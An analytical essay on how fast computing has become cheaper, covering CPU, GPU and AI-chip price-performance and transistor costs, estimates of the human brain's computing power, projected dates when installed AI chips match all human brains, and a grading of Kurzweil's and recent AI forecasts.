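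The clock speed of Nordhaus's typical machine rose from about 180 megahertz in the 1990s to 1.8 gigahertz in 2000 to 2006. At that pace, a typical chip would have reached around 800 gigahertz by 2025, but fast desktop processors run at about 6 gigahertz.

As transistor numbers kept rising, manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processor cores on each chip. More cores help with work that divides into independent parts, but they do little for a task whose steps must happen in order. Coyle and Hampton (2023) measured the effects in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, which extends Nordhaus's series to 2022. They used industry benchmarks that score central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in most computers, on how quickly they finish one task and how many tasks they complete in a given time. They also looked at graphics processing units (GPUs), which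 contain thousands of simple arithmetic units working in parallel and now do most AI computing.

| Period | CPUs, many tasks at once | CPUs, one task | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 1.2 years | 2.7 years | not measured |
| 2005–2015 | 2.8 years | 4.8 years | 2.1 years |
| 2015–2022 | 5.9 years | about 12 years, if it grew at all | 3.7 years |

The table shows how long computing per dollar took to double, using whole-number arithmetic for the CPUs. With decimal arithmetic on a single task, computing became more expensive after 2015. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI may have pushed up the price of suitable processors, and that the pandemic's chip shortages added to the increase. Their sample leans towards high-end servers, so it may not describe laptops or phones.

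When different chips improve at such different rates, the average depends on which ones people buy. Coyle and Hampton lacked figures for how much computing people do on each kind of chip, so they tried several assumptions. From 2015 to 2022, computing per dollar grew at a rate that would double it in about 16 years if GPUs had reached only 5% of total computing by 2022, but in under four years if they had reached half.

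### What a transistor costs

Transistor density is still increasing, though slowly. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia and Apple, began mass production with its N2 or "2 nanometre" process at the end of 2025. (These names no longer refer to any measured length on the chip.) TechSpot puts the gain in density at roughly 15% over the previous process, N3, which came about three years earlier. At that rate density would double about every fifteen years, although some earlier steps were larger. The number of transistors in a product can rise faster than density, because manufacturers now join several pieces of silicon in one package.

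Cost per transistor, Moore's original concern, depends on the price of a wafer, the silicon disc that manufacturers cut into chips. The reports collected in TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) give different prices for N2 wafers. An N3 wafer costs around $20,000. If an N2 wafer costs 10 to 20% more and holds 15% more transistors, the cost per transistor changes by no more than about 4% in either direction. If the wafer costs 50% more, the cost per transistor rises by 30%.

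Other trade-press estimates are closer to the higher figure. HWCooling's *TSMC’s 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* gives about $30,000 a wafer for N2 and a possible $45,000 for its successor, A16. However, TrendForce reports that N2 needs few additional exposures to extreme ultraviolet light, one of the costliest steps in manufacturing, and that this keeps the cost of each chip competitive. TSMC does not publish its prices, so all of these numbers are uncertain. But even at the lowest of them, the cost of a transistor is not close to halving every two years. TechSpot reports a view that this cost has hardly fallen since the 28-nanometre process, whose wafers cost about $3,000 each in 2014.

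In *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, the analyst Ben Bajarin (2026) models the cost of manufacturing a billion transistors on a large AI chip as rising from about $5.40 on TSMC's N5 process to about $11 on A16. He is more confident that the cost rises than he is of the exact figures. Manufacturing defects affect very large chips more, so the increase may be smaller for phone chips.

A doubling of this cost has a limited effect on AI because transistors account for a small share of an AI chip's price. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors and uses a version of the N5 process, so by Bajarin's figure its transistors cost roughly $430 to make. The chip sold for about $26,000 in 2025. The rest of the price covers memory, packaging, testing, design and, above all, profit. Price-performance can therefore improve for years while transistors become more expensive, if designers get more work out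 of each one or competition cuts the profit margin.

### AI chips since 2023

In 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips grew by 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. That is a doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90% interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years.

For each quarter, Epoch divided the combined performance of all the chips sold, across 24 models, by the total that buyers spent on them in 2025 dollars. Models that sold more therefore count for more. Performance means the maximum number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so 100 trillion eight-bit operations per second count the same as 50 trillion sixteen-bit ones. By this measure, a dollar bought about 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second in early 2023 and about 1.4 × 10^12 in late 2025.

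Most of the growth came in one burst. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Because there was only one burst in the three years, the estimate is sensitive to the method, and comparing just the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% a year instead of 49%. A longer comparison gives some support to the 49% figure. Nvidia's GB300 from 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but delivers some 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold, which also means it doubled about every 1.7 years.

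Real programs seldom reach the maximum speeds on a specification sheet, and Epoch's prices cover the chip but not the server, the building or the electricity. The prices for Google's and Amazon's chips are close to what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, while the prices for Nvidia's include a large profit. Part of the apparent advantage of Google's chips comes from this difference in what the prices include.

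Epoch AI had earlier analyzed 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. It found a doubling time of about 2.5 years and judged anything under two years implausible. That analysis measured 32-bit arithmetic and gave every GPU equal weight, including many that nobody used for AI. The shorter doubling time in the new estimate may therefore reflect the change of method as much as faster progress.

A study of one manufacturer over a longer period found a similar result. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) compared 102 Nvidia chips released from 2007 to 2025 and estimated a separate trend for each characteristic.

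| Characteristic | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, 16-bit arithmetic | 62% | 1.4 years |
| Speed, 32-bit arithmetic | 51% | 1.7 years |
| Memory capacity | 23% | 3.3 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.4 years |
| Launch price | 15% | 5.0 years |
| Power consumption | 5% | 15 years |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 8% | 9 years |

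These prices are not adjusted for inflation. Epoch's growth rate without that adjustment is 45%, close to the 41% here, even though the two estimates cover different periods and Epoch includes other manufacturers.

Speed has grown fastest because Nvidia added circuits that do only the matrix multiplication central to neural networks. It introduced these "tensor cores" in 2017, a year after adding hardware for 16-bit numbers. Together they made 16-bit arithmetic roughly ten times faster. Power use grew slowly because a standard expansion card can draw only about 300 watts, so computing per watt improved faster than computing per dollar. The best chips now exceed that limit. Nvidia's top model used 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 in 2025. Prices also rose, so computing per dollar grew more slowly than speed.

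Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can reach the arithmetic units, has grown much more slowly than arithmetic speed. Programs that spend most of their time waiting for data gain little from faster arithmetic, and for them value for money has doubled about every nine years, rather than every two. High-precision scientific computing has also fallen behind. The speed of 64-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's best chips has declined since 2022, because the company gave the space to the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. Much of the recent growth has therefore been in low-precision arithmetic.

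### Kurzweil's formula against 2025 prices

Kurzweil's formula gives about 5 × 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2025, doubling about every 11 months. Epoch's figure of 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar comes to 1.4 × 10^15 for $1,000. Dividing by eight converts this to about 1.8 × 10^14 eight-bit operations per second, roughly 300 times less than the formula gives.

The size of the gap depends on what counts as a calculation and on which chip the buyer chooses.

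| Chip and operation | Operations per second for $1,000 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Average purchase, 4-bit | 3.5 × 10^14 | about 140 times |
| Average purchase, 8-bit | 1.8 × 10^14 | about 300 times |
| Average purchase, 16-bit | 8.8 × 10^13 | about 600 times |
| Average purchase, 32-bit | 4.4 × 10^13 | about 1,100 times |
| Google's TPU v6e, 8-bit | 4.5 × 10^14 | about 110 times |

The TPU v6e has the best value of any chip in Epoch's data, but this is calculated from Google's own cost, which an outside buyer would not pay. Dividing by the number of bits is also approximate. Halving the width usually doubles the speed, but Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia's B300 does 4-bit arithmetic about 3.1 times as fast as 8-bit. For a chip like that, converting a 4-bit score into 8-bit operations overstates the 8-bit speed by more than half.

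Two adjustments favour Kurzweil. The first is for inflation, because his formula uses constant dollars, presumably of about the year 2000, and US consumer prices have since risen by a factor of nearly 1.9. This cuts every shortfall in the table almost in half, and the main one to a factor of around 150. The second is for the formula's switch in 2000 to neural-network calculations, which are at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. If 32-bit arithmetic counts as conventional, the formula implies about 5 × 10^14 such operations for $1,000, which is 11 times what the average purchase delivers, or six times after inflation. The gap nearly closes if 8-bit arithmetic on an AI chip also counts as conventional. But these chips are made for simple neural-network calculations, so it is hard to see which calculations would then be the cheaper kind.

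Kurzweil's formula predicts 24 doublings from its 2000 value by 2025. Epoch's eight-bit figure represents about 16, some of which came from switching to numbers with fewer bits. Sixteen doublings in 25 years is a gain of around 70,000-fold, so anyone who predicted in 2000 that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper was right, but the growth did not accelerate as the formula predicted. Kurzweil's curve now rises 2.2-fold a year and Epoch's 1.5-fold, so the ratio between them grows by almost half every year.

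If Epoch's trend continues in eight-bit operations, $1,000 will buy Kurzweil's estimate of one brain's computing power around 2037 instead of his date of 2023, and that of all human brains together around 2094 instead of 2049. The 90% interval for the doubling time gives a range of 2082 to 2118 for the second date. That range greatly understates the uncertainty, because the calculation extends three years of data over almost seventy years.

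### What keeps the trend going

Past growth required a rapidly rising research effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared the growth of chip density with the effective number of researchers working to achieve it. They found that doubling density at the usual pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Density doubled about 22 times over those 45 years or so, while the number of researchers doubled about four times. An industry whose sales are growing quickly can afford that, but it becomes difficult over longer periods, because another century at the same rates would require about 600 times as many researchers as today. If extra researchers multiply the rate of progress, this record implies that a is about 0.8 in the general equation for knowledge, dW/dt = c × W^a, rather than Kurzweil's 1. With a fixed number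 of researchers, knowledge would then grow only as about the fifth power of time.

Bloom and colleagues may overstate the decline because they measure only density, and chip research also reduced power consumption and improved reliability. If computers take over the research, as Kurzweil's model assumes, the number of effective researchers could grow with the stock of machines, and the shortage of human engineers would no longer matter. But that depends on what AI will be able to do, which we cannot determine from the price record.

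Factories have also become more expensive. Bajarin estimates that capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion for the N5 process and costs $28 to $30 billion for the newer N2 and A16. At the last major transition, manufacturers could reuse 60 to 70% of their equipment. They can reuse much less now, because the newest processes change the shape of the transistor and deliver power from the back of the chip. Bajarin thinks these costs would have severely slowed progress in leading-edge chips without AI, since few other customers could justify paying them.

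Specialised chips have compensated for much of this, but some of their gains can happen only once, such as the gain from replacing general-purpose circuits with tensor cores. Number formats have halved three times, from 32 bits to 4, roughly doubling speed each time, and they can halve only twice more before reaching a single bit. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that this source of growth can continue. They also criticise "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, which claims that GPU performance grows 25-fold every five years. Some versions of it compare 16-bit speeds on old chips with 4-bit speeds on new ones, and so give nearly twice the rate of progress that Del Sozzo and colleagues find.

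Lower profit margins could also make chips cheaper. Bajarin puts gross margins on AI chips at around 75%, so buyers pay about four times what the chips cost to produce. Even if competition removed the whole margin, prices would fall only about fourfold, which equals two doublings, or a little over three years of progress at Epoch's rate.

Larger budgets have done more than any of this to increase the amount of computing that companies buy. In Epoch's data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose from about $3.8 billion in early 2023 to $60 billion in late 2025, a factor of 16. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold over the same period, so the computing power sold each quarter rose about 40-fold. The money also pays for the factories and research that make the next chips possible. But spending can't grow this fast for long, because at the same rate, annual purchases of AI chips would exceed the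 present output of the world economy about six years after the end of 2025.

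## Computing power compared with human brains

Companies have bought AI chips so fast that the world's computers may soon perform more operations per second than all human brains combined. How soon depends on how fast they keep buying and on how many operations per second would match one brain. Nobody can measure that second figure directly, because a brain does not execute instructions. Each neuron adds up the signals it receives through junctions called synapses and sends out an electrical pulse, or spike, when the total is high enough. Brain-equivalent computing is the speed a computer would need to do the same job, so the figure depends on how closely the computer has to imitate brain tissue.

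### Moravec: scaling up from the retina

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He chose the retina because physiologists understood it well and robot vision programs did something similar. About a million nerve fibres lead from the retina to the brain. Each one reports edges or movement in one patch of the image, and the retina seems to process about ten images a second, so it makes about ten million detections a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. Moravec put the brain's volume at 100,000 times the retina's, which gave him an estimate of 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 operations per second, for the whole brain.

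The retina figure is based on a comparison of two systems that do the same job, which is a strength. It is probably somewhat low, because physiologists have since found that the retina does more than Moravec assumed. The mouse retina, for example, has more than thirty types of output cell, each of which responds to a different feature of the scene.

The scaling is much less reliable. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, a history of his own forecasts, Moravec says he first scaled by the number of neurons and got 10^13, then switched to volume. The neuron counts in his 1998 chapter, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, would give only 10^12. His volume ratio also looks too high. He describes the retina as less than a centimetre square, but anatomists put its area at about 11 square centimetres. With a typical thickness of a quarter of a millimetre, the retina has about 1/5,500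 of the brain's volume, which lowers the estimate to about 5 × 10^12.

Moravec himself pointed out that his figure is probably too low for simulating individual neurons. It allows each neuron about 1,000 instructions per second, and a neuron can send 1,000 finely timed spikes in that second. He was estimating what very efficient programs would need to imitate the combined work of groups of about a thousand neurons. Robot vision researchers had written such programs for the retina, but nobody had written them for most of the brain, so his hardware estimate assumes a great deal of success with software.

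### Kurzweil: counting synapses

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per connection per second, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. This method does not require knowing what any part of the brain does.

Later anatomical research supports his total of 10^14 connections. In 2024 a team from Google and Harvard published a map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and counted about 150 million synapses in it. The whole cortex has a volume of roughly half a million cubic millimetres, so at that density it contains about 7.5 × 10^13 synapses.

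The rate of 200 per second is harder to defend. Some neurons can fire that fast, but neurons in the cortex seem to average about one spike per second or less. At one per second, Kurzweil's method gives 10^14, the same as Moravec's figure. But Kurzweil also counts each signal at a synapse as one calculation. If neurons do complicated processing on the signals they receive, that count is too low, and the two errors partly cancel.

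### Carlsmith: a range from four methods

Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, reviewed the evidence in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He consulted more than 30 experts and gave his results in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). One operation is an addition or multiplication of decimal numbers.

One of his four methods models the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what people can do. Another, like Moravec's, scales up from a program that matches part of the brain. A third starts from the energy the brain uses, and the fourth from the amount of information its neurons can pass to one another.

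The mechanistic method resembles Kurzweil's but uses more careful inputs. Carlsmith assumes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, and 1 to 100 operations per spike at each synapse. Multiplying these ranges gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He argues that the brain's other signalling processes, such as slower chemical ones, would not add much to this.

*New report on how much computational power it takes* concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, and puts the probability that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. These figures are for running a suitable program and exclude the computation needed to find one.

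Neuroscientists have since published mixed evidence on how much computation is needed to imitate a neuron. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial neural networks to reproduce, millisecond by millisecond, the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron, and needed five to eight layers to do it. Running such a network for every neuron in the human brain would take roughly 10^21 operations per second, although an imitation that needs less computation may exist. In 2024 a large collaboration published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a simulation in which each neuron simply adds up its inputs and fires past a threshold. The simulation correctly predicted many of the neurons involved when a fly tastes sugar and extends its mouthparts to feed, so for that behaviour,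 at least, the wiring mattered more than the details of each cell.

| Estimate | Operations per second for one brain | Brains matched by one Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10^14 | 20 |
| Carlsmith, central figure | 10^15 | 2 |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10^16 | 0.1 |

The last column uses the H100's maximum speed of about 2 × 10^15 eight-bit operations per second. By two of the three estimates, a single H100, a chip on sale since 2022, has more computing power than a human brain.

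### The world's AI chips against eight billion brains

A worldwide comparison requires a count of installed machines. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many AI chips the main designers have sold and converts them to H100-equivalents by their maximum eight-bit speed. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI later used a figure of 20.2 million sold through the end of 2025 and assumed that chips take three months to go into operation. On those figures, the chips running at the end of March 2026 could perform about 4 × 10^22 operations per second, enough to match 400 million brains by Moravec's estimate, 40 million by Carlsmith's and 2 million by Kurzweil's.

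The computing capacity that companies add each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). If additions keep growing at a steady rate, total capacity will eventually grow at that rate too. The two rates are already close, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the total tripled in 2025.

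If one brain performs B operations per second, the number of doublings before machines match eight billion brains is:

doublings = log2(8 × 10^9 × B / (4 × 10^22))

This gives about 4 doublings for Moravec's estimate, 8 for Carlsmith's and 12 for Kurzweil's. The table converts these doublings to approximate dates, counting from the end of March 2026.

| Time for installed computing to double | Moravec | Carlsmith | Kurzweil |
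|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months, the recent pace | 2029 | 2032 | 2035 |
| 18 months | 2032 | 2037 | 2044 |
| 1.7 years | 2033 | 2039 | 2046 |
| 3 years | 2039 | 2049 | 2062 |

The row for 1.7 years shows roughly what would happen if spending on chips stopped growing and all further growth came from Epoch's recent trend in price-performance. Even then, machines would match all human brains before 2050 on each of the three estimates.

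Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that machines would pass the combined computing power of human brains before 2030. If installed computing keeps growing at its recent pace, he will be right using Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, but about five years late using his own estimate. For machines to pass Kurzweil's estimate by his date, installed computing would have to double about every four months from March 2026. His forecast for total computing power has held up much better than his formula for the price of computing, because companies have spent much more on chips.

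Uncertainty about the brain affects the crossover date more than uncertainty about the machines. Carlsmith's mechanistic range, from 10^13 to 10^17, puts the crossover between about the end of 2026 and the end of 2036 at the recent pace of growth. Most of Epoch's intervals for chip sales span a factor of about two, which moves the date by nine months. Real programs also run well below a chip's maximum speed, and if the average chip did useful work at a third of that speed, the crossover would come about 14 months later. But the count leaves out phones, personal computers and ordinary servers, so it understates the total.

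### Whether the recent pace can continue

Electricity could rule out some of the early dates. The largest AI data centre by computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*, is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents and draws 1,246 megawatts. That works out at 845 watts for each H100-equivalent. Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of leading chips doubles about every 2.7 years. If Colossus 2 is typical and efficiency keeps improving at that rate, the computers in the table's first row would draw:

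- about 175 gigawatts in 2029 for Moravec's estimate, or 5% of the world's present electricity generation
- about 900 gigawatts by the start of 2032 for Carlsmith's, or a quarter of it
- about 8,000 gigawatts in 2035 for Kurzweil's, or more than twice all of it

The world's electricity supply is unlikely to triple in nine years, so a crossover in 2035 by Kurzweil's estimate would need much faster gains in efficiency. Slower growth in computing power would reduce the electricity needed, because chips would have longer to improve. With a doubling every 18 months, the computers needed for Kurzweil's estimate would arrive in 2044 and draw about a tenth as much power as in 2035.

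Growth has already slowed. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year since then, with weaker evidence of a further slowdown. Funding may also tighten. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 projection that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. Companies can borrow, and Epoch AI's analysis of Anthropic's expansion found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But a company cannot increase its spending faster than its income indefinitely. The middle rows of the table therefore seem a better guide than the first row for dates more than about five years away.

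### Hardware without the right software

A fast computer does nothing intelligent without a suitable program, which is the usual objection to arguments from hardware. The history of AI gives this objection some support. By a widely used estimate from Epoch AI, OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. A brain running at Carlsmith's 10^15 operations per second performs about 10^24 in its first thirty years. By these estimates, training GPT-4 took about twenty times as much computation as a brain performs in thirty years, yet GPT-4 still made mistakes in simple planning and counting that few adults would make.

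The comparison is slightly unfair to the machine, since a person's brain also benefits from evolution. But Moravec noted that the human genome has only a few billion bits, far too few to specify the connections of 100 billion neurons. Evolution must have supplied a general layout and rules for learning, and experience shapes the detailed connections. Whatever GPT-4 lacked may therefore have a short description, although evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce it.

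Moravec thought that machines would need knowledge as well as speed. In the 1998 discussion of his paper, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies hosts, he wrote that most human intuition is unconscious and depends on terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as trillions of operations per second. He expected machines to acquire this knowledge more easily than people do. Each animal has to learn for itself, but a company can train one program on a very large computer and copy the result into any number of smaller ones. Today's AI companies do much the same, serving customers with thousands of copies of a model produced by one expensive training run.

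The main reply to the software objection is that computing power helps researchers find the software. Researchers have known how to train neural networks with several layers since the 1980s, but these networks became the best method for recognising objects in photographs only in 2012, when a team in Toronto trained a large one on two graphics chips. The same general approach has kept improving with more computing power and data. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

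Better algorithms have contributed at least as much. In *AI Is Getting Cheaper Faster Than Any Other Transformative Technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The price-performance of chips grows only about 1.5-fold a year, so the remaining factor of nearly nine comes from other sources, mostly better training methods and smaller models that perform as well as larger ones.

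This figure is evidence against Moravec's original claim that AI programs improve about as fast as the computers available to researchers, since AI has recently improved much faster. But progress in algorithms is hard to separate from progress in computers, because researchers discover better algorithms largely by running experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, and that it used about half its computing that year to serve users and half for research and development. In 2024, most of its research computing went to experiments and a minority to the final training of models it released.

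In 1998, Hanson asked Moravec how much extra progress more chips would produce, and this remains the main point of disagreement. If software progress is limited mainly by experiments, it will slow when the growth of computing slows. If it is limited mainly by ideas, software could keep improving on a fixed stock of chips, especially once AI systems can supply ideas.

### Where AI exceeds experts and where it falls short

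The best evidence on whether computing power has yielded intelligence is the current abilities of AI systems, which are very uneven. In mathematics, they have surpassed the best human specialists on several famous problems. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations and no fewer. Andreas Maier's report, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, notes that decades of human work had lowered the exponent only to about 2.37, and that many researchers expected the answer to be 2. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the possible shapes of four-dimensional space.

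AI still fails more often than it succeeds at ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as design and data analysis, measuring how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that its newest public model scored 41.3%, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

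AI models show a similar weakness in AI research. In *Can AI Automate AI R&D Yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method to match a recent human-designed one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

Part of the difference probably comes from how easy each kind of work is to check. A computer can verify a formal proof, so a model can practise on millions of problems and learn from every success. It is much harder to check whether a client is satisfied with an animation, and a freelance project may go wrong at any of dozens of steps. If this explanation is right, AI will improve most slowly at work whose quality only becomes clear much later, however many chips are available.

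Recent progress also shows that capability follows hardware only loosely. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, while the world's AI computing power grew less than threefold. A forecast of that rise based on the number of installed chips would have been badly wrong. The score can't exceed 100%, so its growth will have to slow.

### Why operations per second do not measure intelligence

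Operations per second measure how much arithmetic a machine can do, but the usefulness of that arithmetic depends on how it is organised. A person needs 80 seconds to multiply two five-digit numbers by hand, and by Moravec's estimate the brain performs the equivalent of 8 × 10^15 instructions in that time. A few hundred neurons wired for the task could do the multiplication in milliseconds. The amount of computing needed to match a brain therefore varies enormously with the task, and Moravec's figure of 10^14 instructions per second holds only if the rest of the brain is about as efficient as the retina.

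Computing power is not a reliable measure of intelligence in brains either. An elephant's brain has about three times the volume of a human one, so by Moravec's method it would have three times the computing power, but few people would call elephants three times as intelligent as humans. The elephant's brain also has about three times as many neurons, though most of them are in the cerebellum, a region that mainly coordinates movement.

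Operations per second is an incomplete measure even for comparing one AI chip with another. A chip running a large language model spends much of its time moving data from memory or waiting for other chips. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while eight-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Measured in doublings, growth in operations per second missed more than a third of the improvement.

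Memory changes the comparison with brains even more. Moravec estimated that the brain's 100 trillion synapses store about one byte each, or 10^14 bytes. He noted that this was about one byte for every instruction per second, the same ratio as in the computers of his time. AI chips have far less memory for their speed. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, about 25,000 times less than his ratio would give a chip of its speed. If every H100-equivalent has about that much, the chips running in March 2026 matched 400 million brains by Moravec's estimate of speed but only about 16,000 by his estimate of memory. Matching eight billion brains would take 19 more doublings of memory. At one doubling every nine months, that would take until about 2040, but memory has been growing more slowly than speed.

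That calculation assumes that every machine mind needs its own memory, as every person does. But a chip can use one copy of an AI model to answer many people at once. Dividing the world's computing power into "brains" therefore gives a rough sense of scale, but not the number of separate thinkers.

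## How well such forecasts have done, and how far trends can be extended

In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil predicted what the world would be like in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. The first two dates have passed, so others can now grade many of his predictions.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised the grading of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and published the results in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He divided the predictions into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each one on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine of the eighteen people who offered to help did so, each working in a different random order, according to Armstrong's companion post on the method. Volunteers on the website Youtopia graded the same statements separately. In 2020 Armstrong repeated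 the exercise with 105 statements about 2019, and 34 people returned grades.

In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil graded his own predictions for 2009 and judged only three of the 147 wrong.

| Year and grader | Statements | True or mostly true | In between | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, Kurzweil | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| 2009, Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
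| 2009, Youtopia volunteers | 172 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019, 34 volunteers | 105 | 24% | 10% | about 65% |

For Kurzweil, "in between" means partly correct, and for the volunteers it means that they could not decide.

Kurzweil interprets his predictions generously. He predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counts this as correct because people carried smartphones in their shirt pockets and pinned music players to their blouses. He also predicted that most portable computers would lack keyboards, and he counts cameras and MP3 players as portable computers. When a technology was still a few years away, he called the prediction "essentially correct" because he had made his forecasts by decade. Some of this is fair, but few readers in 1999 would have taken "embedded in clothing" to include a phone in a pocket.

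The percentages also depend on how the grader divides the text into predictions. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports an earlier count in which Kurzweil found 108 predictions in the same book and judged 102 of them entirely or essentially correct. Many of the statements are also not independent of each other. In the 2019 round, the graders unanimously marked five statements false, and all five concerned virtual reality or lifelike remote communication.

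The grades also don't measure how hard a prediction was to make. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong told the volunteers to ignore difficulty, so "people will breathe oxygen" would count as true. They gave their highest accuracy rating to the prediction that a human underclass would still be an issue. Armstrong thought that even 30% was much better than chance for predictions this specific, and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. That seems reasonable, though nobody can say exactly what score chance would give.

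The fall from 42% to 24% suggests that Kurzweil's forecasts are less reliable over longer periods. Some of the failed forecasts may still come true later. If he is consistently ten years early, most of his 2019 list should be true by 2029. If he expects everything to happen twice as fast as it does, the list should come true around 2039. Grading the list again in both years would help to separate the two explanations.

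### Recent forecasts of AI

Forecasts of AI itself, by contrast, have lately tended to underestimate progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

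| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

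Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters and still missed badly on the first two. The faster progress of 2024 continued, but he explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether it would, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one.

Other forecasters did better over a shorter period. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, their median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They expected a higher score by the end of 2025 than Todd expected by the end of 2026. Their forecasts for two other tests were fairly close, and the one large error, on a cybersecurity test, was again an underestimate. "Almost everyone" is a little too strong, but few of the errors in either review were overestimates.

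Most forecasters underestimated what AI systems could do, but they correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. This is one reason to treat AI's capabilities and its economic effects as separate questions.

### Being right about AI and wrong about the mechanism

Kurzweil's record on AI is better than his record on computers. His date of 2029 for human-level AI seemed far too early to most researchers in 1999 and now looks reasonable, even though computing is far more expensive than his formula predicted. Larger budgets and better algorithms made up for much of the difference.

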